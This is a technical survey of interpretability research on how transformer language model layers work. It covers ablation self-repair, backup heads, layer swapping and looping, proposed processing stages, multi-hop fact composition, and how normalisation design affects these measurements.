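Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then lowers the logit by only 0.21 instead of 0.5, and the difference of 0.29 counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough guide.

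A third possibility is that ablation removes the target of an existing opposition. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave this way. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the main mechanism. They studied four models judging whether statements are true, in which one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (reversed) and measured the contribution of later components, such as neurons:

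$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

For instance, a component with $\gamma = -0.5$ and a contribution of its own of 0.2 normally opposes the verdict by 0.3, but supports it by 0.2 at the neutral point, without anything switching on. Of the 81 components tested, 52 had a reliably negative $\gamma$ and 16 had a reliably positive one. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in this setting.

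A steady, proportional response doesn't rule out refinement, because the overshooting process responds the same way. But Ahmad and colleagues used only statements that the models judged correctly, which counts against refinement. A component that opposes the verdict in normal operation therefore lowers the score of a right answer. That doesn't correct a mistake, though it might make the model better calibrated.

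Backup heads fit refinement better. In the sentences about John and Mary, these heads copy the name strongly only after researchers remove the main copying heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, and a known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time. When the heads were ranked by how much that effect grew after the main heads were removed, the figure was 94%. Rushing and Nanda gave backup heads the state that the main heads normally read, and the backup heads began to copy names. It seems that both kinds of head respond to the same cue, and that the main heads usually remove it by copying the name first.

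However, the backup heads' response doesn't seem to depend on whether the answer is already in the stream. McDougall and colleagues found that the name's unembedding direction had little influence on most of these heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar result in Pythia-410M. Removing ten heads that retrieve information from the text strengthened the backup response and almost eliminated copy suppression. Hiding those ten heads' output from the backup heads alone did not trigger the backup response, so the signal that triggers it must reach the backup heads by a less direct route.

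## Are the layers repeated steps or distinct stages?

If neighbouring layers take similar steps, swapping two of them should barely matter. In 2024, Lad and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using a million tokens of ordinary text. They deleted one layer or swapped one pair of neighbours at a time, without retraining.

Models with a change to layers away from the ends of the network kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token, and models with more layers lost less accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Changing the first layer severely damaged the models and made their predictions very uncertain. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions stayed mostly the same.

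### A harmless swap has two explanations

To see what a swap tests, suppose that both updates, $f_l$ and $f_{l+1}$, are computed from the same state $h$, and let $J_l$ be the Jacobian of layer $l$'s update. To first order, the normal order produces

$$h + f_l + f_{l+1} + J_{l+1}f_l$$

The last term is layer $l+1$'s response to what layer $l$ has just written. In the opposite order that term becomes $J_l f_{l+1}$, so the swap changes the state by

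$$J_l f_{l+1} - J_{l+1} f_l$$

This difference is zero if the two layers are the same function. It is also zero if neither layer's update depends on the other's, however different the updates are. A harmless swap is therefore consistent with both the claim that layers repeat one step and the rival view that they contribute independently.

Replacing one layer with a copy of another tests whether the layers are the same function or independent votes. The replacement changes nothing in the first case, but in the second the network loses one vote and counts another twice.

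### Repeating one layer is the worst change

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) replaced a range of middle layers with copies of the centre layer in Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model from 2023, and BERT-Large, an older text model. They compared this with skipping the range, running it backwards or in random order, and running its layers in parallel on the same input and averaging their outputs. They also tried feeding that average back into the same parallel layers for two more passes.

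The table compares their ranking with a toy model in which five middle layers are pure votes. Each layer adds a fixed vector of length 1, and the five vectors are at right angles to each other. The error is the distance between the altered state and the normal one.

| Change to the middle layers | Error in the toy model | Result in Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the centre layer | 4.47 | Worst by far, soon no better than guessing |
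| Skipped | 2.24 | Second worst |
| Parallel, one pass | 1.79 | Better than skipping |
| Parallel, three passes | 0.89 | Best |
| Reversed | 0 | Better than one parallel pass |
| Random order | 0 | Better than reversed, close to the best |

Removing the middle layers worked better than replacing them with copies of the centre layer. If every layer performed the same step, the copies would have done the least harm of any change in the table. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation but perform different operations on it.

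The result also counts against a weaker version of refinement, in which each layer corrects a different kind of error. Once the centre layer had corrected its kind of error, further copies of it should have had little left to do, so using them in place of the other layers should have done about as much damage as skipping those layers. Evidently the copies kept changing the state. In the altered Llama model, successive states drifted away from each other and their variance exploded in the last two layers, while skipping layers left the usual pattern of similarity between states intact. Jastrzębski and colleagues saw a similar effect when they repeated the last block of an image network.

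The toy model also explains why extra parallel passes help. Averaging five layers delivers a fifth of each one's update, so five passes are needed to deliver the full update. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. They suggested another reason, that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input, but the same trend would appear if the layers' updates simply added up.

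The order of the layers matters in real models, however, which it wouldn't if each layer's output were purely a vote. Accuracy fell gradually as more layers were reordered, and reordering hurt Pythia-6.9B more than Llama. The losses were largest on mathematical and reasoning problems. In one example, the parallel version of Llama set up the right calculation for a shopping bill but gave the price of three items at $16.50 each as $50.50 instead of $49.50. Some layers must therefore depend on what earlier ones produce, at least on tasks of this kind.

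### Repeating a sequence of layers

A repeated step might consist of several layers working together. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looped every possible range of layers in Gemma2-2B three times, without retraining. Looping any range lowered the model's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Averaging the looped states with the original one stabilised the model, and the best range was then layers 10 to 13. In the other models they tested, the best ranges were also roughly 40% to 60% of the way through the network.

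With this averaging, two Gemma models improved in 10 of 12 comparisons. But every gain was smaller than the stated margin of error, and Lys and colleagues had chosen the ranges by their performance on one of the six benchmarks. Llama-3-8B improved in only two of five comparisons. *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) also reports modest and uneven gains for Qwen3-4B, 1.67 percentage points overall. If ordinary models have a refinement step that can be repeated, running it again adds very little.

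Looping works better in models adapted to it, and in those models the order in which the layers run matters. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) compares two ways of looping layers 9 to 17 of a 28-layer model. Running the whole block repeatedly raised accuracy on longer reasoning problems from 70.0% to 78.7%, while repeating each layer in place gained only 0.8 to 1.7 points. On a test with short stories, repeating single layers moved the hidden state 3.0 or 6.8 times as far as one pass did, depending on the step size, compared with 1.5 times for the block, so too little movement doesn't explain the smaller gain.

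In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026), many looped models, which run the same block of layers repeatedly, settled into a cycle. Each layer's state approached its own fixed point, so the states stopped changing between passes but still differed between layers. Within each pass, the block also went through a sequence of stages much like that of an ordinary model, so a network can repeat the same steps and still have distinct stages.

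### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues suggest that the different operations in an ordinary language model might be four overlapping stages, each with its own signs.

In the first stage, called detokenization, the model assembles tokens into words and names. This requires information from nearby tokens, and attention does concentrate more on the previous five tokens in the early layers than in later ones. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP receives only the current token. The first layer therefore acts almost as an extension of the embedding table, and every later layer depends on it, which helps explain why deleting it is so harmful.

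The next stage, feature engineering, builds up information about meaning. Probes that tested whether a word has the same sense in two sentences became more accurate until about the middle of the network, then less accurate. The logit lens, meanwhile, showed little progress toward predicting the next token.

Prediction ensembling starts about halfway through the network. In this stage, the model turns these features into candidate tokens. MLPs contribute more, and "prediction neurons" become common. Each of these neurons raises the scores of a particular set of tokens, such as those ending in "-ing".

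In the last stage, residual sharpening, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons, which raise them, and the output distribution narrows. To test this, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice. Repeating layers in the second half of the network made the predictions more confident. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of depth also improved accuracy on some benchmarks. The accuracy gain is better evidence than the added confidence, because a model can become more confident without being right more often.

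The layer swaps give the best evidence that some layers refine a shared result. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues moved a layer one place earlier and compared its output with what the displaced layer normally wrote there. In the second stage, the moved MLP's output resembled the displaced MLP's usual output more than its own. The moved layer was therefore partly doing the work normally done at that depth, which would not happen if each layer cast a fixed vote. In the third stage, MLPs wrote much the same thing wherever they were placed, and their output was nearly at right angles to their neighbours', so they look more like specialised voters.

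The division into stages is less certain than the individual measurements behind it. Most of the evidence for the stages consists of curves that rise or fall over many layers, and averages over all tokens can hide differences in how individual tokens are processed. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), presents the stages as a hypothesis, with approximate boundaries, and allows that several may occur in one layer.

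### Early, middle and late blocks

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) finds that the layers of larger and newer models form three blocks. It mainly uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reports layer numbers as percentages of depth. At each layer, the Jacobian lens assigns every token a direction in the residual stream. The researchers compared these sets of directions across layers with centred kernel alignment, which scores two layers highly if the same pairs of tokens have similar directions in both.

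The scores grouped the layers into an early block covering roughly the first third of the network, a long middle block and a small late one. Together with other statistics from the lens, they placed the middle block between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. The readouts in the middle block tended to carry abstract content that persisted from token to token, then switched in the late block to the token the model was about to produce.

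A high score within a block doesn't show that its layers share coordinates, because rotating all of a layer's directions together leaves the similarities between them unchanged. The researchers note that sampling only 25 evenly spaced layers makes the transitions between blocks look sharper than they are, and that in some models the change was more gradual or the blocks contained smaller blocks. All these measurements use the lens, so the border at 38% might mark the depth at which the lens starts to work rather than a change in the model.

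### What happens to a blend of two words?

Another experiment in the same paper avoids that second problem. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two country names. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the embeddings of the two names, the model received

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences each, and recorded the state at the blended word after every sampled layer. They then measured how far the state had moved from the one for pure B, $h_B$, toward the one for pure A, $h_A$:

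$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h(\alpha)-h_B)\cdot(h_A-h_B)}{\|h_A-h_B\|^2}$$

This share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer. In the early layers, it rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about 38% of depth onward, it stayed near 0 until $\alpha$ reached a threshold, then jumped to nearly 1. The measurement uses only the model's own states, not the lens, so it is independent evidence that the model starts treating its input differently at about the depth where the lens places the border.

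An average over many sentences could look balanced even if each state represented only one country. For each pair, the researchers therefore looked at individual sentences at the value of $\alpha$ that was most ambiguous on average. In early layers most shares were near 0.5, so the individual states were blends. Halfway through the middle block the shares clustered near 0 and 1, so the same blend became one country in some sentences and the other country in others.

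### A sharp threshold can develop gradually

The jump in this experiment occurs as $\alpha$ increases at a fixed layer, not from one layer to the next. The researchers also measured the width of the threshold, the increase in $\alpha$ needed to raise the share from 0.1 to 0.9. This width fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of depth, a range that includes six of the 25 sampled layers, so the sharp response developed over about a fifth of the network.

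One small step, repeated, can have the same effect. Suppose each layer changes the share according to

$$s \rightarrow 3s^2 - 2s^3$$

This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves every other value toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Over five layers, a share of 0.45 becomes 0.43, 0.39, 0.34, 0.26 and then 0.17. If the share starts at $\alpha$, the width of the threshold shrinks from 0.80 to 0.61, 0.43, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.13 over the same five layers. All five layers perform the same operation, so they don't form distinct stages.

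The experiment shows that the model's response to a blend changes greatly with depth, but not that a new stage begins at 38%. It may even be better evidence for refinement than for stages, because when the researchers altered the draft, later layers pushed it toward one of two consistent readings. It is unclear whether this improved the draft, since a blend of two countries has no right answer and never occurs in ordinary text.

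Earlier work suggests that this sharpening accumulates over layers. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) blended two states after the first layer and measured the effect on the final state. As the blend shifted from one text's state to that of an unrelated text, the final state hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Untrained models responded almost linearly, and the jump became sharper with training and model size. In the 28-layer Qwen2-1.5B, blending after layer 7 produced a smoother response than blending after layer 1. If a single layer after the seventh had done all the sharpening, the two responses should have been about equally sharp.

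### Borders or gradual change?

The evidence so far favours a compromise. Neighbouring layers can refine the same kind of information, but the kind of information changes over the whole depth of the network. This is close to what Greff and colleagues proposed for image networks. In a language model, as in a vision transformer, any borders must come from training, and different measurements place them differently:

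| Study | Models | What it compares | Borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Llama2-13B | Directions of the states | After layer 1, at 10% of depth, and before the last layer or two |
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia and others | Attention, neuron types, readouts | After the first layers, about halfway, and near the end |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Token directions from the lens | At about 38% and 92% |

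The three studies used different models and measurements, so their borders needn't match exactly. All three found that the two ends of the network differ from the middle. The evidence for a border in the interior is much weaker, because the reported positions of 10%, 38% and 50% are too far apart to confirm one another.

Measuring every layer would help distinguish a real border between stages from a gradual change. If a property changed steadily by a total of 1 over a fifth of the network, samples 4% of depth apart would show five steps of 0.2, and samples 1% apart would show 20 steps of 0.05. At a real border, most of the change would remain in a single step however finely we sampled. A gradual change could still produce visible blocks if it were faster at some depths than at others, but its steps would keep shrinking as we sampled more finely.

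Moving layers would test whether a border between stages matters to the computation. If refinement happens within stages, moving a layer five places within its stage should do much less harm than moving it five places across a border. Jacobs and colleagues found such a contrast in the image model DINOv2, though they did not make the two kinds of move equal in distance. In language models, the neighbour swaps did severe damage only at the ends of the network, not halfway through. But a swap moves each layer by only one place, which may be too little to expose a border. Lad and colleagues found that, around the halfway point, moved layers became much less similar to the ones they displaced, so longer moves would be most informative there.

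## Do later layers compute new results or only adjust the prediction?

Csordás and colleagues found that the way layers use each other's results also changes most clearly in the middle of a language model. They asked whether deep models use their depth for multi-step composition. A layer can read only what earlier layers have written, so a calculation with several dependent steps needs several layers in sequence. If models use their depth this way, later layers should depend heavily on earlier ones, and harder problems should use more of the network.

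Most of their main results come from running Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from 2024, on just 10 random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They chose maths because skipping or reordering layers does the most damage there.

### A change near the middle

The first measurement was the length of each update relative to the length of the stream. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention updates. The growth of the stream explains a gradual decline in the ratio, but not a sudden drop.

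The cosine similarity between each update and the residual stream changed sign at about the same depth. It was mostly positive near the input, negative for the rest of the first half, and positive in the second half. Csordás and colleagues interpret negative values as erasing features, values near zero as writing new ones, and positive values as strengthening existing ones.

The positive cosines are weaker evidence for refinement than they seem. The part of an update that points along the stream only makes the stream longer, and the final normalisation removes differences in length, so only the part at right angles to the stream can change the prediction directly. For example, an update 10% as long as the stream turns it by 5.3 degrees if the cosine between them is 0.3, and by 5.6 degrees if it is −0.3. The sign of the cosine is therefore a poor guide to how much a layer changes the prediction,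 or whether it adds anything new.

### What depends on the later layers?

Skipping a layer gives more direct evidence. Csordás and colleagues ran each text twice, once normally and once without the update from layer $s$, and compared what every later layer $l$ wrote:

$$\frac{\|f_l(h_l) - f_l(\bar{h}_l)\|}{\|f_l(h_l)\|}$$

Here $\bar{h}_l$ is the state in the run without layer $s$. A value of 0 means that layer $l$ writes the same update with or without layer $s$. They recorded the largest value over all tokens and problems, because some late layers might be needed only rarely.

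Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later updates considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the output about as much. The later layers therefore contribute to the prediction, but mostly independently of each other. This counts against composition and also against a strict form of refinement, in which each layer would respond to the current prediction. Independent layers are more like the votes in the ensemble account.

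They then skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. At the same depth, the logit lens predictions began to move closer to the final output in KL divergence, and their top five tokens began to match the final ones.

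The architecture explains part of the result for future tokens. What a layer adds at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in a higher layer, so the last layer can't affect them at all. This explains a decline toward the top of the network, but not why the effect nearly disappears halfway, when half of the attention sublayers are still to come.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly adjusts the probability distribution for the current token and doesn't compute results that later steps can reuse. They found much the same in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and in the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers hardly built on results from earlier tokens, and the model didn't start combining them until around layer 40.

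A result can be new even if no later token reuses it. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied how the 32-layer Llama-3-8B adds three numbers and gives the total as a single token. They stopped tokens from sharing information in the first 15 layers by replacing each state with its average over many sums that had the same token in that position. They then let the last token read the others in only the next two layers. The model still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C sums that it normally gets right. Since no state could contain even A + B before layer 16, the last token must have computed the total in roughly the second half of the network. The logit lens showed the answer clearly from about layer 24.

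The unmodified model seems to use the same route, because accuracy dropped on every arithmetic task when Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last token's access to the other tokens in the first of those two layers. But the restricted model failed almost completely on word problems and Python code, so those tasks must need more than this route provides.

The test on future tokens can't distinguish a layer that computes such a total from one that only adjusts the current prediction, because no later token needs the total. The test that includes the current token is more informative. Layers that build a total step by step should depend on each other, but in the ten problems tested, the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B showed little dependence on each other.

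### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues tested how long a model needs each part of a problem by replacing one token's state at one layer with an average state and measuring how much the answer changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens affected the answer to a multi-step arithmetic problem until about the middle of the network, and none did after that. If the model worked step by step, numbers needed for later steps should stay important for longer, so the researchers concluded that the model was not composing results.

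However, the sums studied by Mamidanna and colleagues would produce the same pattern. Once the last token has received all the numbers, erasing them at their original positions has no effect, whatever computation follows at the last token. The test therefore shows when information leaves a position, but not when the model does the calculation.

Csordás and colleagues also summarised each level of difficulty with a depth score:

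$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The importance $e_l$ is the average effect of skipping layer $l$ on later layers at future tokens, so the score rises when a model relies more on late layers. In tests with 20 examples per level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of competition problems from the MATH dataset, or with the number of facts needed to answer questions from the MQuAKE dataset. But this score, too, leaves out what a layer does only for the current token. The MATH levels also rate whole problems, and a harder problem may need a longer written solution without needing more layers for any one token.

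Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to 12 models based on Qwen 2.5. They defined effective depth in three ways: where the cosine between update and stream turns positive, where the logit lens's KL divergence falls below half its maximum, and where its top five tokens begin to overlap clearly with the final ones. These are the results for four of the models on GSM8K, as a share of all layers:

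| Model | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that each measure stays roughly constant as models grow. But the measures disagree too much for them all to show how much depth a model uses. More than half of the 7B model's layers add little by the cosine measure, but only about a tenth do by the overlap measure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability. In one small model, the effective depth by the KL measure was layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME 2024, a much harder maths competition.

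Hu and colleagues also report that effective depth doesn't depend on difficulty. The cosine measure supports this, since between GSM8K and AIME 2024 it rose in three models, fell in four and stayed the same in five. There was a small difference between AIME and HellaSwag, an easier test that asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. Seven models had a greater effective depth on AIME and none had a smaller one, but this could reflect the difference between maths and everyday text rather than difficulty. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more depth either, so Hu and colleagues attribute these models' better answers to the extra text.

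If deeper models don't use their extra layers for harder problems, they might spread the same work over more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training linear maps from every layer of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 48-layer 14B model. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the researchers describe the larger model as a stretched version of the smaller one.

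The linear maps support a broad similarity, but they could miss a small addition because their error depends on the length of the part they fail to predict. If a new intermediate result were 10% as long as the full state and at right angles to the rest of it, it would account for only 1% of the squared length, and the match could still look good. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

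Transformers can learn to use more depth for later steps of a problem. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, and all of them learned to do this, most clearly a looped mixture-of-experts model. But they based this finding on a visual check of only four examples. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on the same kind of problem barely changed how it used depth.

### Family stories with a known number of steps

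Curth and colleagues wanted to control the difficulty of their test and confine the computation they were studying to one token. They used family stories, like the one about Juan and Kenneth, that take 2 to 10 steps to resolve and stop just before a one-word answer. They tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories for each number of steps.

In most of the smaller models, correct answers began to appear in the logit lens at the same layer for every story length. In some of the largest models, including Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. We would expect this pattern if longer chains need more layers.

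They also used causal patching to trace how information moves between tokens. They changed one family word in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored the original state at one layer and position at a time. If restoring a state brings back the original answer, that state carries the information the later layers use. In longer stories, the information began to spread from the changed word to later tokens at an earlier layer. It also reached the last token earlier, though not in a second set of stories with more varied relationships. The models therefore used more layers for longer stories partly by starting sooner, which is compatible with the second half of the layers mainly adjusting predictions.

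About two-thirds of the way through every model, the readouts gave family words a very high probability. In almost all models this probability fell again in the last layers, which doesn't fit simple refinement. In Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on 10-step stories reached 50% at intermediate layers and dropped to 10% at the end, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suggest that this model may have performed worse because they didn't use the chat format it was trained on.

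The late fall in the answer's probability is evidence against a steadily improving answer, but not necessarily against descent on the loss. The model's task is to predict the next token, and a blank is a plausible one if the text resembles a worksheet. Lowering confidence can also reduce the average loss. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model's top answer is right half of the time. A probability of 0.99 for that answer gives an average loss of 2.3, while a probability of 0.5 gives only 0.69.

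Fine-tuned models adapted more clearly to story length. When Curth and colleagues updated all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, correct answers appeared later for longer stories, especially in the larger models. These models did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps, perhaps because they had run out of layers. They also lost their general language ability, and the largest GPT-2 model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 14 to over 1,000.

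Another group of models was fine-tuned with LoRA, which made only small changes to their attention weights. These models handled the longer stories, and most kept much of their language ability, but their answers appeared at about the same layer regardless of story length. But causal patching showed that both groups used more layers to combine information when the story was longer. Pretrained models may adapt so little because they need many of their layers for ordinary text.

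### Combining two facts in one pass

Questions that combine two stored facts test composition more directly, because the model has to supply the intermediate result itself. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it must first identify John Lennon, unless it has learned a shortcut from the song to Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity and each fact a hop. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, removed questions that a model could still answer without being given the song or the word "performer".

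They read the models' states with Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into a different prompt and has the model generate a text description of it. The table gives the average layer at which this first worked for questions the models answered correctly, and the share of questions for which it worked at any layer.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, after "Imagine" | Final answer, at the last token |
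|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (49%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (46%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (63%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |

The bridge entity appeared before the answer in every model, and Biran and colleagues detected information passing between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. This is good evidence of composition. But all the average layers in the table are in the first half of the network, so a model could combine facts this way and still use its second half mainly to adjust the prediction.

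However, Patchscopes may detect the answer too early. Biran and colleagues copied each state into every layer of the other prompt, so a state from layer 13 could pass through many more layers, and those layers might complete the second hop. In cases where a single update at the last token of LLaMA 3 8B favoured the predicted word, the first such update came at about layer 27 on average. The second hop could therefore happen anywhere between layer 13 and about layer 27.

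Models often fail on questions that combine two facts, even when they answer correctly about each fact separately. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes identifies the bridge entity, which links the two facts, too late, after the layers that hold the second fact. They copied the hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the model again from there. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

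That criterion is easy to meet, because a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of succeeding by luck, 39% of questions would have at least one success. But the successes were concentrated in particular layers, which luck alone would not explain. At the last token, copying from upper layers into lower ones worked best.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this kind of failure in an eight-layer model trained on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop questions during training, and always failed if it hadn't. The first fact did not need to have appeared in them.

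The same layers can adjust a prediction for one input and compute a new result for another. When the question asked for a single fact, the model had computed the answer by layer 5, and one linear map from that layer reproduced the final state almost perfectly. The upper layers only had to turn the answer into an output. In a two-hop question, layer 5 contained the bridge entity, which links the two facts, and the upper layers still had to retrieve the second fact. They had learned to do this only for facts that served as the second hop in training.

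When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, the model answered every kind of two-hop question. Looped models extend this idea, and *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) finds that signs of one entity in a chain fade as signs of the next grow stronger. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) instead proposes adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, so that the model learns to treat the entity as the same thing in the input and the output.

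Large models have similar trouble with facts they learn through fine-tuning. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one was real.

Models don't always work through longer chains in hop order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity, which appeared at layer 5.6. They found no reversal on two-hop questions. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, and later attention sublayers select the relevant ones.

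The model is unlikely to have followed four hops by layer 4, so these early answers are probably guesses based on association. For example, a question that asks for a continent has only a few possible answers. If later layers confirm or replace such a guess, the model could be refining it and following a chain of facts at the same time.

By the end of 2025, the best models had become much better at combining facts in one pass. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required models to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

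Gemini reached those scores with filler, which meant counting from 1 to 300 after the question. Without it, the model scored 46% and 18%. Filler gives the model more positions to work at in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many steps can build on one another. Since filler helped so much, a shortage of layers can't be the only reason these questions are hard.

### Why averages can miss composition

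An average over all tokens can hide the few that need composition. Suppose that skipping a late layer changes the output by 0.5 on 1% of tokens and by 0.02 on the rest. The average change is about 0.025, close to the 0.02 we would see if the layer did nothing important for any token. Curth and colleagues make this criticism of Hu and colleagues' measures, which average over all the tokens of an answer.

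Tokens differ widely in how deep in the network their predictions settle. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) recorded the layer at which each token's logit-lens readout first came close to the final output. In one answer from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with 36 layers, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while the answer itself and tokens after "+" and "=" settled only in deep layers.

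Across eight model variants and four benchmarks, answers with more tokens that settled in roughly the last 15% of layers tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.69. But each correlation was computed from only five groups of answers, and two of the 32 were negative. A token may also settle late because the lens can't decode its earlier states, even if the model has already computed it.

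The apparent importance of a layer also depends on how researchers score the answers. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. When they scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers also substantially hurt performance.

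That difference could come from composition, but it could also come from small errors that accumulate as the model writes. If removing a layer makes one token in 100 wrong, only about 37% of 100-token answers will contain no error.

In their skipping tests, Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect on any token, which reduces the averaging problem and makes the weak effects in the second half of the network more convincing. But a maximum can reveal a rare computation only if the sample contains one. If one token in 10,000 required late composition and their ten problems had 2,000 tokens in total, the chance of including at least one such token would be 18%. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 tokens.

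## Which architectures encourage or break refinement?

A late layer can have a small average effect because few tokens need it or because the architecture limits how much it can change the state. Pre-norm, the most common design, limits late layers in this way.

Suppose the embedding and every update have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which is roughly true before training. Their squared lengths then add, so after $l$ updates the residual stream has length $\sqrt{l+1}$. When $l = 3$, the next update is half as long as the stream and turns it by 27 degrees. When $l = 63$, the next update is an eighth as long and turns it by 7 degrees. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the same growth and notes that a layer can overwrite the stream only if its output is about as long as the stream. Small updates in late layers are therefore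 not enough to show that the answer is nearly finished.

### The same updates under two designs

The original transformer used post-norm, which normalises the stream itself after every addition:

$$h_{l+1} = \mathrm{norm}(h_l + f_l(h_l))$$

With the same updates as before, each sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, and normalisation shrinks it back to 1. Every new update is then as long as the stream, and everything older shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ at each layer. This table gives the cosine between an intermediate state and the final state in a network with 63 updates:

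| Updates still to come | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.004 |
| 32 | 0.71 | below 0.0001 |

None of these updates improves an answer. But the pre-norm network takes smaller and smaller steps, approaches its final state smoothly and keeps a trace of everything its layers wrote, so it seems to do well on measures of similar steps, convergence and persistence. The post-norm network does badly on all three with the same updates. A measurement shows that training has produced refinement only if the result is better than the same architecture would give with random updates.

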